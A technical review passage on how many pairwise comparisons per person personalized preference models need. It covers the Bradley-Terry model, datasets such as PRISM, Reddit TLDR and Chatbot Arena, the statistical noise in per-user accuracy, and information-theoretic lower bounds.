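# How many comparisons per person a personalized preference model needs

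## What is being counted, and how accuracy for one person is measured

A personalized preference model predicts which of two AI responses a particular person will prefer. It learns from that person's past choices between other pairs of responses, usually with help from many other people's choices. Chatbot developers want these predictions because a chatbot can answer the same request in many ways, and people disagree about which answer is best. For example, one reader may want three sentences while another wants the full reasoning. A model that could predict each reader's preference could be used to pick the right answer for each, or to help train a chatbot that adapts to its user.

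Each choice takes the person some reading and thought, so it matters how many the model needs. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gave its model nine choices from each new simulated user, while *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tried 30, 100 and 300. To compare these numbers, we need to know what counts as a choice and what the model is supposed to achieve with it.

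### From comparisons to scores

A comparison, which researchers also call a preference pair, is one person's judgment that response A to a prompt (what the user typed) is better than response B. It records only which response the person ranked higher. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* that a single choice doesn't show whether the person picked the response for its content or its presentation.

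To get predictions out of comparisons, researchers fit a reward model, which gives every response a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both would not change it. We therefore can't learn from comparisons alone whether a response is good in any absolute sense.

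To fit the model, the computer repeatedly adjusts its parameters to reduce the total penalty over all comparisons in the data. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to the choice the person actually made. For example, if A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.7, A has a 62% probability of being chosen, so the penalty is 0.47 if the person chose A and 0.97 if they chose B. In many of the experiments, an existing language model first converts the prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers, and fitting adjusts only a small layer that turns the list into a score.

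A population model is a reward model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons. Suppose 60 of every 100 people prefer the shorter of two answers. The population model scores the shorter answer about 0.4 higher, because σ(0.4) is roughly 60%. It then predicts the shorter answer for everybody, so it is wrong about the same 40 people each time. In a personalized model, the score r(A, u) depends on the person u as well as on the prompt and the response. Such a model could be right about all 100 people if it can use each person's comparisons to identify which group they belong to.

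Experimenters split the people in two. Comparisons from seen users go into training the shared parts of the model. New users (most papers call them "unseen") arrive afterwards, and each brings a support set, the few comparisons that the model may use to adapt to that person. Further comparisons from the same person form a test set, which the model never sees during adaptation. Per-user accuracy is the share of the test set that the adapted model predicts correctly:

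Acc(u) = (u's test comparisons in which the chosen response scores higher) / (all of u's test comparisons)

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) average accuracy over people, so that everyone has the same weight. Others pool all the test comparisons, which gives more weight to people who made more of them. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) had to mix the two in one set of results because two of the methods they compared had pooled scoring built in.

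The size of the support set doesn't include comparisons from other people. Bose and colleagues adapted their model to a new simulated user with nine comparisons, but the shared part of the model had already learned from 45,000 comparisons (45 from each of 1,000 seen users).

### What "needs" can mean

A learning curve plots per-user accuracy against the number of comparisons in the support set. The population model appears as a flat line because it doesn't use the support set. The break-even number is the number of comparisons at which the curve rises above that line. For a person with ordinary tastes, this may happen late or never, because the population model already predicts their choices well. A model that learns one person's tastes from scratch starts at 50% accuracy and must first catch up with the population model. A model that starts as a copy of the population model is already at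 that level, though a few unrepresentative comparisons can make it less accurate than when it started.

Eventually the curve reaches a plateau, where more comparisons from the same person no longer raise accuracy noticeably. People do not always answer the same comparison the same way, so even a very good model levels off below 100%.

"How many comparisons does it need?" may therefore mean how many the model needs to break even or how many it needs to come near the plateau, and the second number can be many times the first. It may also mean how many comparisons it takes to verify that the personalized model does better for this one person. Those comparisons have to come from the test set. A model could break even after 20 comparisons, but confirming this could require a thousand more from the same person.

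### The people and the simulated people

Most of the evidence comes from six datasets. Real people made the choices in PRISM, Reddit TLDR and Chatbot Arena, while the users are simulated in PersonalLLM, P-SOUPS and HelpSteer2 (as personalization researchers use it).

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and asked each to hold six conversations with language models. Two were on any subject, two on the person's values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100. The best-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers per turn.

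PRISM contains ratings, so researchers create comparisons by taking two answers to the same message and counting the higher-rated one as preferred. Four ratings yield six pairs this way, and the published totals work out to at most about 45 pairs per person. Ryan and colleagues discarded pairs with nearly equal ratings, along with prompts and pairs unlikely to divide opinion, and kept a median of 22 pairs per person. Bose and colleagues report fewer than four training examples per person from the same source. Six pairs from one set of four ratings also give a model less information than six choices on different subjects, so 22 comparisons in PRISM are less evidence than 22 separate choices would be.

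Some of the data under the name PRISM is simulated. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) draws on about 110,000 choices that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made while playing the part of PRISM participants from their survey profiles, so the paper belongs with the simulated evidence.

Reddit TLDR, which Stiennon and colleagues released in 2020, instead has few people with very long records. Workers read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, then chose the better summary. Forty workers made at least 50 choices each, and those 40 averaged close to 4,000. Researchers typically give the model only 100 or 150 comparisons from each seen worker and 50 from each new one, and use the rest for testing. The dataset's weakness is that workers judged summaries of strangers' posts, which probably reveals less of a person's taste than judging answers to their own questions would.

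Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and can vote for either one, declare a tie or mark both as bad. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analyzed 128,317 votes from two later releases and found 17% ties and 15% "both bad", so nearly a third of the votes have no winner. The older release that most personalization researchers use has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, an average of two to three each. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) found only 115 users with at least 25 votes. After removing ties and setting test votes aside, Xu and colleagues were left with 38 users. Results on individual Arena users therefore describe only the most active visitors, who make up less than 1% of the total.

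The simulated datasets avoid the shortage by using artificial users. For *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) collected eight answers from strong language models to each of 10,402 prompts and had ten existing reward models score all of them. Each simulated user is a set of ten randomly drawn weights, and the user's score for an answer is the weighted sum of the ten reward models' scores. One setting controls how alike the users are, ranging from users who each nearly copy a single reward model to users who all approach the same average. Zollo and colleagues state that they do not claim to depict human behavior closely. Bose and colleagues made the task even easier by pairing each simulated user's favorite among the eight answers with that user's least favorite, a clearer choice than real users usually face.

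Xu and colleagues built users for HelpSteer2 in much the same way. Human annotators had rated its responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and each simulated user is a set of weights on those five ratings. The combined preferences therefore don't belong to any real person, even though people gave the ratings. P-SOUPS, from Jang and colleagues in 2023, is more artificial. Its personas combine three either-or preferences, on expertise, informativeness and style, which ensures that some personas disagree on almost every comparison. Dong and colleagues add that such simulated users are perfectly consistent, unlike real people.

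| Dataset | Who chooses | People | Comparisons per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Real participants, own prompts | 1,500; 723 after filtering by Ryan and colleagues | Median 22 after filtering |
| Reddit TLDR | Real workers, summaries only | 40 | About 4,000 (Bose and colleagues); about 3,750 (Cai and colleagues) |
| Chatbot Arena | Real visitors, own prompts | 13,383; 115 with at least 25 votes | Mean 59 and maximum 380 among the 115 (Gârbacea and colleagues) |
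| PersonalLLM | Simulated: weights on ten reward models | 1,000 seen and 1,000 new (Bose and colleagues) | 45 seen, 9 new; 1,000 more for testing |
| HelpSteer2 | Simulated: weights on five human ratings | 50 seen and 50 new (Xu and colleagues) | 50 seen, 10 to 50 new |
| P-SOUPS | Simulated: three either-or tastes | 6 (Dong and colleagues) | About 53,000 for all six together |

### How noisy one person's accuracy is

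Suppose a model's true accuracy for one person is 65%, meaning the figure it would reach over an endless supply of comparisons. A test set of n independent comparisons gives an estimate of that figure, with a standard error of

√(0.65 × 0.35 / n)

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. Here it is about 15 percentage points with 10 test comparisons, 5 points with 100 and 1.5 points with 1,000. Estimates usually fall within two standard errors of the true value, so with 10 comparisons, a model with a true accuracy of 65% could easily measure between 35% and 95%. Xu and colleagues tested on 571 Arena comparisons from 38 people, or about 15 each, so the standard error for each person's accuracy is about 12 points.

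Noise of this size can look like a real difference between people. Cai and colleagues report accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users, and on PRISM their own method averages 38% for this group, well below guessing. But if a model were exactly 65% accurate for everyone and each person had 10 test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37% through bad luck alone. When each person has few test comparisons, a low average in the bottom tenth is weak evidence that some people are hard to predict.

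The same caution applies to the rankings that Gârbacea and colleagues computed. They fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to the votes of each of the 115 active Arena users, scored every language model for that user, and compared each personal ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.04, or almost none, and they concluded that individual tastes diverge dramatically from the aggregate. But the average user had made only about 59 choices among about 20 models, so each model had appeared about six times. Rankings from so little data would correlate poorly with the overall ranking even if everyone had the same taste. Elo, a different rating method, gave an average correlation of 0.43 from the same votes, which suggests that much of the divergence comes from the estimation.

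### Verifying a gain for one person

Determining whether a personalized model beats the population model is harder than measuring the accuracy of either one, because the difference between them is small. Suppose the two models disagree on 15% of one person's comparisons. On the other 85%, they are both right or both wrong, so those comparisons don't show which model is better. When they disagree, exactly one is right. If that is the personalized model in 9% of all comparisons and the population model in 6%, the personalized model is more accurate by 3 percentage points.

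Each test comparison scores +1 if only the personalized model is right, −1 if only the population model is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gain in accuracy from personalization, here 0.03, or 3 percentage points. Exactly one model is right on 15% of comparisons, so the variance of a single score is 0.15 − 0.03², or about 0.149. After 100 comparisons, the standard error of the gain is 3.9 percentage points, which is larger than the gain.

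A conventional test accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of comparisons it takes is

n = (1.96 × √0.15 + 0.84 × √0.149)² / 0.03² ≈ 1,300

The two models would disagree on about 195 of those 1,300 comparisons, with the better model right on roughly 117 and the other right on 78. The 1,300 figure assumes that both models are tested on the same comparisons, which is more efficient. If each model had its own test set, and their accuracies were 65% and 68%, each set would need about 3,900 comparisons.

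Bigger gains take far fewer comparisons to confirm. If the two models disagreed on 20% of comparisons, with the personalized one right on 15% and the other right on 5%, about 155 comparisons would be enough. A heavy user with unusual tastes could supply that many. For a 3-point gain, even the most active user in the older Arena release has far too few, with 380 prompts, and so does every PRISM participant. Of the three human datasets, only Reddit TLDR has large enough test sets, with around 2,000 comparisons per worker.

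The average gain over many people can be measured much more precisely than one person's gain. If 500 people each complete 20 test comparisons, the standard error of the gain is 8.6 points for any one person, which is far too large to be useful, but about 0.4 points for the average over all 500. The average's standard error is still under half a point if the true gain varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 5 points. An experimenter could then be confident that personalization helps by 3 points on average, but could not identify any one person it had helped.

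The number of people limits how precise this kind of average can be. With the same variation between people, the average over the 20 new users in a typical Reddit TLDR experiment has an uncertainty of 1.1 points, however many comparisons each user has made. The number of comparisons can also limit precision. Ryan and colleagues report margins of error of 4 to 6 points either way on their filtered Arena data, even after pooling all the test users, and the improvement from adding personal descriptions to their best reward model falls within those margins.

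The largest human test of this kind measured whether people liked a model's responses, not whether a model predicted their choices. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 original PRISM participants two years later and had each of them talk to four models without knowing which was which. People preferred the model trained on their own past ratings to an off-the-shelf one, but its advantage over a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings was marginal.

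## How much a person's own data can add to the population model

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues found that a personalized model had a small advantage over a pooled model. The advantage may have been small because the personalized model learned too little about each participant, or because participants agreed so often that there was little to gain. More comparisons per person can help in the first case, but not in the second.

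### What it is worth to know who is asking

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe the problem as a game. A player picks one of two responses to a prompt and wins if a randomly drawn person prefers it. Let z be the probability that this person prefers response A. It varies from person to person, and E[z] is its average over the population. A player who has to pick before learning who the person is should always take the response with the higher average, and wins with probability

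max(E[z], 1 − E[z])

A player who first learns who the person is, and knows that person's z, wins with probability

E[max(z, 1 − z)]

The informed player never does worse on average, because picking the same response for everybody is still an option.

Suppose 51% of people always prefer A and 49% always prefer B. The uninformed player picks A every time and wins 51% of the rounds, while the informed player wins all of them, a gain of 49 percentage points. If the split is 90/10, the uninformed player wins 90% of the rounds, and knowing the person adds only 10 points. When everyone is certain of their preference, the gain equals the minority's share of the population.

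Real people don't always pick their favorite. If everyone does so only 80% of the time, the informed player wins 80% of the rounds. The uninformed player wins 50.6% in the 51/49 population (0.51 × 0.8 + 0.49 × 0.2) and 74% in the 90/10 population, so the gains shrink to about 29 and 6 percentage points. In general, if a share m of the population is in the minority and everyone picks their favorite with probability q, the gain is m(2q − 1).

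A 51/49 split can also occur when everyone is nearly undecided and picks A 51% of the time. Both players then win 51% of the rounds, so knowing the person doesn't help. The vote count would be the same if the population had two firm camps, so telling the two cases apart requires several choices from the same people.

These gains apply to a single pair of responses. If people split 80/20 on half of all pairs and agree on the rest, perfect knowledge of everyone's tastes adds an average of 10 percentage points to accuracy. Barreto and colleagues point out that when all users share the same preferences, a model that can distinguish between them can't be more accurate than one that can't, and it may need more training data to match it.

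### Room for personalization in three datasets

Dong and colleagues measured how much users disagree in P-SOUPS, Reddit TLDR and PersonalLLM. They call a pair of responses controversial if at least one user chooses differently from the others, and highly controversial if at least 30% of users disagree with the majority. They also computed how often each user's choice matches the majority's. A perfect population model would reach this accuracy for that user, so the average over users corresponds to the uninformed player's winning rate.

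The last two columns of the table show the accuracy of a population model and of the best personalized model, both trained on the largest set of comparisons that Dong and colleagues used for each dataset (35,000 to 100,000).

| Dataset | Users | Controversial pairs | Highly controversial | Match with majority, lowest to highest user | Population model | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
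| P-SOUPS (simulated) | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | 49% | 86% |
| PersonalLLM (simulated) | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | 74% | 88% |
| Reddit TLDR (real workers) | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | 64% | 68% |

Dong and colleagues define the room for personalization as the gap between a non-personalized model's accuracy and the consistency of the user's own choices, which sets the upper limit on accuracy. The simulated users in P-SOUPS are perfectly consistent, so a perfect population model would leave 41 to 49 points of room. For Reddit TLDR, it would leave at most 13 to 19 points, and probably fewer, because some of the disagreement between workers comes from people who would not make the same choice twice.

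The measured gains were 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on Reddit TLDR, which is the order the analysis predicts. With only 1,000 training comparisons, the same kind of personalized model was 2 points worse than the population model on Reddit TLDR, and separate models for each worker were 3 points worse. When people mostly agree, splitting a small dataset among them can reduce accuracy by more than personalization adds.

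Three datasets are a weak test, though, and the disagreement in P-SOUPS is there by design. The share of controversial pairs also depends on group size. If each person departs from the usual choice 15% of the time, independently of the others, a group of five will disagree on 56% of pairs and a group of eight on 73%. Part of the difference between Reddit TLDR and PersonalLLM may therefore come from comparing five people with eight.

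The match with the majority has a similar problem, because each user's own vote counts toward the majority. If five people judged the same pairs by flipping coins, each would match the majority 69% of the time. The 81% to 87% figures therefore probably overstate how well the majority's choice would predict a Reddit TLDR worker outside the group.

The population model scores 64% on Reddit TLDR, while always predicting the majority's choice would score 81% to 87%. A population model could narrow this gap without personal data by better predicting what most workers prefer. It could gain up to about 20 points, five times as much as personalization added in this experiment. Some of those points may be impossible to gain, because the majority choice among five workers is partly a matter of chance. Still, a small gain from personalization doesn't mean that the population model is close to its best.

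### A prediction from Chatbot Arena votes

We can't infer how much chatbot users disagree from the data on five summary workers. Fradkin and colleagues used Chatbot Arena votes to estimate this disagreement, then simulated a router, a program that chooses which language model's answer to show. For each prompt, the router chose among ten models' answers, one from each model. They compared this with always showing the answer from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average appeal in their sample.

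A router that used only the prompt and the ten answers beat the baseline a predicted 54% of the time. A router that also used the user's tastes beat it 65% of the time. In a direct comparison, the second router's answer beat the first's 62% of the time. The 54% is low partly because the first router chose the Gemini answer on 61% of prompts, and each of those counts as half a win.

These win rates are different from per-user accuracy. A 65% win rate means that the user would prefer the chosen answer to Gemini's in 65 of 100 cases, not that the router could predict 65% of the user's choices between two arbitrary answers.

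Fradkin and colleagues evaluated the router's choices with simulated users, so no real person saw them. They first fitted a statistical model to 115,396 votes. In this model, a response's appeal depends on 13 features of its style and tone (such as length, tables, emoji and links), on a factual accuracy score from an AI judge, and on which language model wrote it. The strength of each taste varies across people roughly along a bell curve, and they estimated each curve's average and spread from the votes. By these estimates, a table makes a response slightly more appealing to the average user, but 42% of users would rather not have one, and 46% dislike emoji. The researchers then drew 1,000 simulated users from the estimated curves and used the same model to calculate which responses each would prefer.

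The fitting procedure treats every vote as if it came from a different person. It can still estimate how much tastes vary, because variation makes votes harder to predict. Suppose accuracy and length predict votes well when neither response has a link, but much less well when only one does. The procedure attributes the extra unpredictability to a mix of people who like links and people who dislike them.

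But the votes would look the same if each person wanted links for some questions and not for others. This is the undecided population from the game, where knowing the person doesn't help predict their choices. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate lasting differences between people from changes in one person's taste between votes. Arena identifies only some votes as coming from the same voter, mostly within a single sitting, and the researchers' estimate doesn't use that information. The 65% therefore depends on the assumption that all the estimated differences are lasting. If some are temporary, a person's past choices help less than the simulation suggests.

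The router also received each simulated user's exact tastes, which no real system has. With that information, much of the gain didn't require ten different models. The answer chosen from ten Gemini answers to the same prompt beat a single Gemini answer 61% of the time, and writing the user's tastes into Gemini's prompt did about as well as the ten-model router.

### People who disagree with the majority

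An average gain can come from a large gain for a few people and almost none for everyone else. In Dong and colleagues' experiment with eight simulated PersonalLLM users, user 8 agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The population model correctly predicted 35% of their choices, well below chance. A model trained only on user 8's comparisons correctly predicted 71%.

The personalized model with the best average accuracy reached only 57% for user 8. It learns from everyone's comparisons together and adds a set of numbers for each user, so its predictions for user 8 were held back by data from seven users with different preferences. Those seven were similar enough to benefit from each other's data. For them, the population model averaged 77% accuracy, separate models trained only on each user's own comparisons averaged 82%, and the shared personalized model averaged 88%. For two of the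 seven, the separate model was less accurate than the population model.

The population model was wrong on 65% of user 8's comparisons, but it is still quite informative about that user. Because a comparison has only two outcomes, reversing every prediction would have given 65% accuracy, 8 points more than the shared personalized model. A few dozen comparisons would usually be enough to notice that someone tends to choose the opposite of what the population model predicts, but far too few to learn that person's tastes in detail.

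User 8 is one of PersonalLLM's reward models, and it isn't clear how many real people are like it. Among the five Reddit TLDR workers, even the one who disagreed most with the majority matched it 81% of the time.

### Are some PRISM participants much harder to predict?

PRISM has many more people. Cai and colleagues take the low accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of them as a sign that existing methods struggle with people whose preferences are unusual. They designed a training objective that gives such people more weight.

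But bad luck alone could produce a figure this low if the model's true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had ten test comparisons. About 9.5% of participants would then have four or fewer correct predictions, and they would make up nearly all of the worst tenth. The same calculation for larger groups also comes very close to the reported figures:

| Group | Reported accuracy, seen users | Expected from luck alone, ten test comparisons |
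|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| Worst 20% | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| Worst 50% | 52.8% | 52.8% |

This match depends on the number of test comparisons per person, which Cai and colleagues don't state. They kept participants with at least six conversations, about six on average, and tested on half of each person's data. Conversations in PRISM average 3.4 turns, according to Kirk and colleagues, so three conversations, about half of a person's data, contain about ten turns.

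The number of comparisons in ten turns depends on how researchers pair the responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) pairs the highest- and lowest-rated responses in each turn, which would give about ten test comparisons per person. Ryan and colleagues used every possible pair, which would give about 25. Bose and colleagues, whose setup Cai and colleagues follow, report fewer than four training examples per person, and an equal split would leave about four for testing.

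If everyone had a true accuracy of 65%, chance alone would put the worst tenth of participants at about 21% with four test comparisons each, 37% with ten and 48% with 25. The reported figure is 37.9%, so four is very unlikely and ten fits almost exactly. If there were 25, some participants may really be harder to predict. However, predictions for pairs made from the same four ratings tend to be right or wrong together, which would pull the worst tenth below 48% even if everyone were equally predictable.

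Ten is the most plausible number of test comparisons per person. With ten, the reported figures are what we would expect if the model were equally accurate for everyone, though they don't show that it is. With 12, luck alone would give about 40%, and the reported 37.9% would suggest that true accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of roughly 6 points. Since a difference of two comparisons per person can change the interpretation from no variation to quite a lot, we can't use the 37.9% figure to estimate how many people the model serves badly.

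The results for the special training objective don't settle the question either. Removing the objective lowered accuracy from 37.9% to 37.5% for the worst tenth and from 64.8% to 64.5% overall. Even if the worst tenth were only unlucky, their accuracy would fall slightly whenever a model became slightly less accurate for everyone.

A better test would find the participants whose choices the model predicts worst on one set of comparisons, then measure its accuracy for them on a fresh set. If they were only unlucky, that accuracy would rise to about 65%. PRISM has too few comparisons per person to do this for individuals, but the average over the 60 or so people in the worst tenth of seen users would be fairly precise. In Reddit TLDR, each worker has so many test comparisons that luck hardly matters, but there are only 20 workers, so the worst tenth is two people.

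### When a person's own model learns nothing

For some people, a model trained only on their own data makes no useful predictions. *Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) studied this using people's past writing, such as product reviews, rather than comparisons between responses. For each new writing task, a language model generated up to 30 candidate texts, and a reward model had to pick the one closest to what the person had actually written. Closeness was measured with ROUGE, which is based on how many words and word sequences two texts share.

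Zhang and He trained one pooled reward model on everyone's data and a separate one for each person. They counted a person's model as collapsed if its scores correlated below 0.1 with the true ROUGE scores. On product reviews, 25% of the separate models collapsed, while the pooled model didn't collapse for anyone. The separate models had a slightly higher average correlation (0.43 against 0.40), but they chose worse candidates overall.

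The 25% is five of the 20 people with the longest writing histories, so the rate in a larger population could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. These people had the most data to train on, which should have made collapse less likely.

On a headline-writing task that Zhang and He examined more closely, each collapsed user's candidates had similar ROUGE scores, so the model could keep its training error low by giving every candidate nearly the same score. In comparison data, the equivalent would be a person who repeatedly has to choose between two responses they like about equally.

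Collapse also depends on the training method. Zhang and He trained another set of separate models on the same amount of data from the same people, but these models also estimate how uncertain each score is, which reduces the influence of examples they can't predict. None of them collapsed on any of the five writing tasks.

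## How much one comparison can tell: estimates from theory

When a person's tastes differ from the majority's, a personalized model has to learn them from a series of two-way choices. The minimum number of choices it needs can be calculated mathematically, and depends mostly on how many kinds of people there could be and how consistently they answer.

### Bits per comparison

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the amount you learn from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and it halves the number of possibilities. A comparison has two outcomes, so it gives at most one bit. If there are eight equally likely kinds of person, and people always choose according to their tastes, three well-chosen comparisons narrow the eight to four, then two, then one.

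Real people sometimes choose the response they usually like less. If this happens with probability p, a comparison gives at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

If 20% of answers are wrong, each comparison can provide at most 0.28 bits. Identifying which of eight kinds of person someone is requires three bits, and therefore at least 3 / 0.28, or about 11, comparisons.

| Wrong answers | Most bits per comparison | Minimum comparisons to identify one of eight kinds |
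|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 6 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 11 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 25 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 103 |

These minimums are for near-certainty. Accepting a 5% chance of error lowers the minimum of 11 comparisons to about 9. Noise raises the minimum much more than variety does. Increasing the share of wrong answers from 20% to 40% multiplies it by nine, while increasing the number of kinds of person from eight to 64 only doubles it.

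Most comparisons give less than the maximum. If 90% of people prefer response A, we can usually guess a person's answer, so with 20% noise the comparison gives only 0.10 bits. Comparisons between responses that a person likes almost equally also give little information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison gives at most 0.16 bits when one response leads by one point, and 0.04 bits when it leads by half a point. Pairs that share a response give partly redundant information. The six pairs from one set of four PRISM ratings together give at most 4.6 bits, because four responses have only 24 possible orders.

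### Telling two types of person apart

Suppose half of all users like short answers, half like long ones, and everyone follows their taste 80% of the time. If a new user picks the shorter of two answers, the odds that they like short answers rise from 1:1 to 4:1, because users who like short answers make that choice 80% of the time and the others make it 20% of the time. If the user then picks the longer answer in a second comparison, the odds fall by the same factor, back to 1:1.

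Certainty depends only on the net lead, which is the number of short choices minus the number of long ones. A lead of one gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80% certainty. A lead of two gives 16 to 1, or 94%, and a lead of three gives 64 to 1, or 98%. Reaching 95% certainty takes a net lead of three. The lead grows by an average of 0.6 per comparison (0.8 − 0.2), so this takes about five comparisons on average, or 4.8 more precisely.

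The types may agree on most pairs, for example because the two answers are equally long. If they differ on only a quarter of pairs, three out of four random comparisons give no information about the user's type, and the average number needed rises to about 19. It rises further if people are less consistent. With 35% wrong answers, 95% certainty requires a net lead of five, or about 15 informative comparisons and 61 random ones on average.

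Accuracy improves much sooner than certainty about the user's type. With 20% noise and types that differ on a quarter of pairs, a population model is right 72.5% of the time, and a model that knows the user's type is right 80% of the time. One informative comparison raises accuracy to 77%, achieving more than half of the possible gain. Three raise it to 78.4% and seven to 79.5%. The break-even number in this example is one informative comparison, or about four random ones, because even weak evidence about the user's type improves accuracy.

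A user of a rare type needs more comparisons. If only 10% of people like long answers, the odds start at 9 to 1 against that type. When a user does like long answers, the model needs a net lead of two to rate that type as more likely than not, and a net lead of four to give it a 95% probability.

### Tastes that vary by degree

The ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced in 1950, places each response in a space with d dimensions, such as length and formality. Each person has an ideal point in the same space, where their ideal response would be, and prefers whichever of two responses is closer to it. A comparison shows which side of the boundary halfway between the two responses the person's ideal point is on.

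Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, calculated how much this structure helps. Without it, 100 responses can be ranked in 100! ways, and identifying the right ranking takes at least 525 comparisons. In two dimensions, only about 12 million of those rankings are possible, because responses that lie close together must have similar ranks, so the minimum falls to 24 comparisons. For n responses in d dimensions, the minimum is roughly 2d log₂ n, so it grows in proportion to the number of dimensions but only slowly with the number of responses.

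Jamieson and Nowak came close to this minimum with an algorithm that takes the responses in random order. A pair is compared only if the earlier answers don't determine the result. On average, the algorithm needs a constant multiple of d log n comparisons. In their simulations with 100 responses and error-free answers, it never used more than twice the minimum.

Random comparisons are far less efficient at finding the complete ranking. With 100 responses in two dimensions, it takes about 3,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs to have a 50% chance of determining it. The last details of the ranking depend on comparisons between responses the person likes almost equally, and a random selection is likely to miss some of those comparisons.

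A personalized model can do without those details, since it only has to predict most of a person's choices. In many such models, a person's score for a response is a weighted sum of K features that all users share:

r(A, u) = w₁f₁(A) + w₂f₂(A) + … + w_K f_K(A)

Only the weights differ between people. A classic argument shows why the number of comparisons must grow with K. Suppose a person answers m + 1 random comparisons without error, and the model chooses the weights that fit all the answers with the widest safety margin. With K weights, at most K of the comparisons determine this choice, and removing any other comparison leaves the weights unchanged. Now hold out one comparison at random and fit the weights to the other m. The model can only get the held-out comparison wrong if it was one of those K, so the chance of an error is at most

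K / (m + 1)

With five weights and 49 comparisons, the expected error rate is at most 10%. A model with ten weights would need about twice as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

When answers are noisy, classical statistics gives a similar rule of thumb. Estimating K weights from m comparisons raises the average penalty on new comparisons (the same penalty used in fitting) by about K / (2m). Personalization helps once this increase is smaller than the benefit of knowing the person's weights.

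Suppose the population model is right 65% of the time, the correct personal weights would be right 68% of the time, and both models are as confident as their accuracy warrants. The correct personal weights would then lower the average penalty from 0.647 to 0.627. With a benefit of about 0.02, breaking even takes about 24 comparisons per weight, or about 120 for a model with five weights. If the correct weights would be right 75% of the time, breaking even would take about six comparisons per weight, or about 29 in total.

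The rule assumes the model learns each person's weights from scratch. A model can instead start from the population's average weights and adjust them only as evidence accumulates. If it also knows how much tastes vary, its average performance is at least as good as the population model's from the first comparison onward, as in the two-type example.

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) gives an upper limit on the number of questions its method needs to find a user's favorite among several responses. The limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of features and to one over the square of the gap between the responses' scores, so halving the gap can quadruple the number of questions.

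### Learning what people have in common

Jamieson and Nowak assumed that we know where every response lies and how to measure distance. But a person may care much more about length than formality, or dislike long answers only when they are also formal. In *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, Xu and Davenport (2020) therefore estimated a person's ideal point together with an unknown metric, which determines how much each feature and each pair of features counts toward the distance.

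In d dimensions, the metric consists of d(d + 1)/2 numbers and the ideal point of another d. With ten dimensions, that is 65 unknowns, so one person would have to answer at least 65 comparisons, even if each answer revealed exactly how much closer one response was than the other. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, reduced this by assuming that everyone shares the same metric and only the ideal points differ. With N people, each then has to provide an average of at least

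d + d(d + 1) / (2N)

comparisons. For 100 people and ten dimensions, this is 10.6. Adding more people makes the second term negligible, but each person must still provide at least d comparisons. Ordinary choices reveal only which response is closer, so they take more.

Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, proved that adding more people generally can't make up for having fewer than d comparisons from each person. Suppose each person has given d exact answers, and we pick any metric, even a wrong one. Each person's ideal point has d coordinates, so we can move it until it reproduces all d of that person's answers under that metric. Even with infinitely many people, the data would therefore fit every possible metric equally well.

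This is a serious problem for models that represent each response with 4,096 numbers, because PRISM provides at most about 45 pairs per person. The usual workaround is to assume that preferences have a simpler structure.

Wang and colleagues showed that one such structure is enough. If the responses fall into groups that each vary in only r ways, and enough people take part, r + 1 exact answers per person within a group can reveal the metric for that group. Combining enough groups then gives the whole metric. In a simulation with ten dimensions and 80 groups of responses, each group lying along a single line, two noisy choices per person were enough to recover the metric fairly well.

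Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, restricted the people instead of the responses. They assume that each person's ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes that everyone shares. Each new person then adds at most K unknowns instead of d, so Wang and colleagues' impossibility result no longer applies. For a new user with m comparisons, after training on N seen users who also made m comparisons each, Chen and colleagues prove that the expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most roughly

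√((d² + dK²) / N) + √(K / m)

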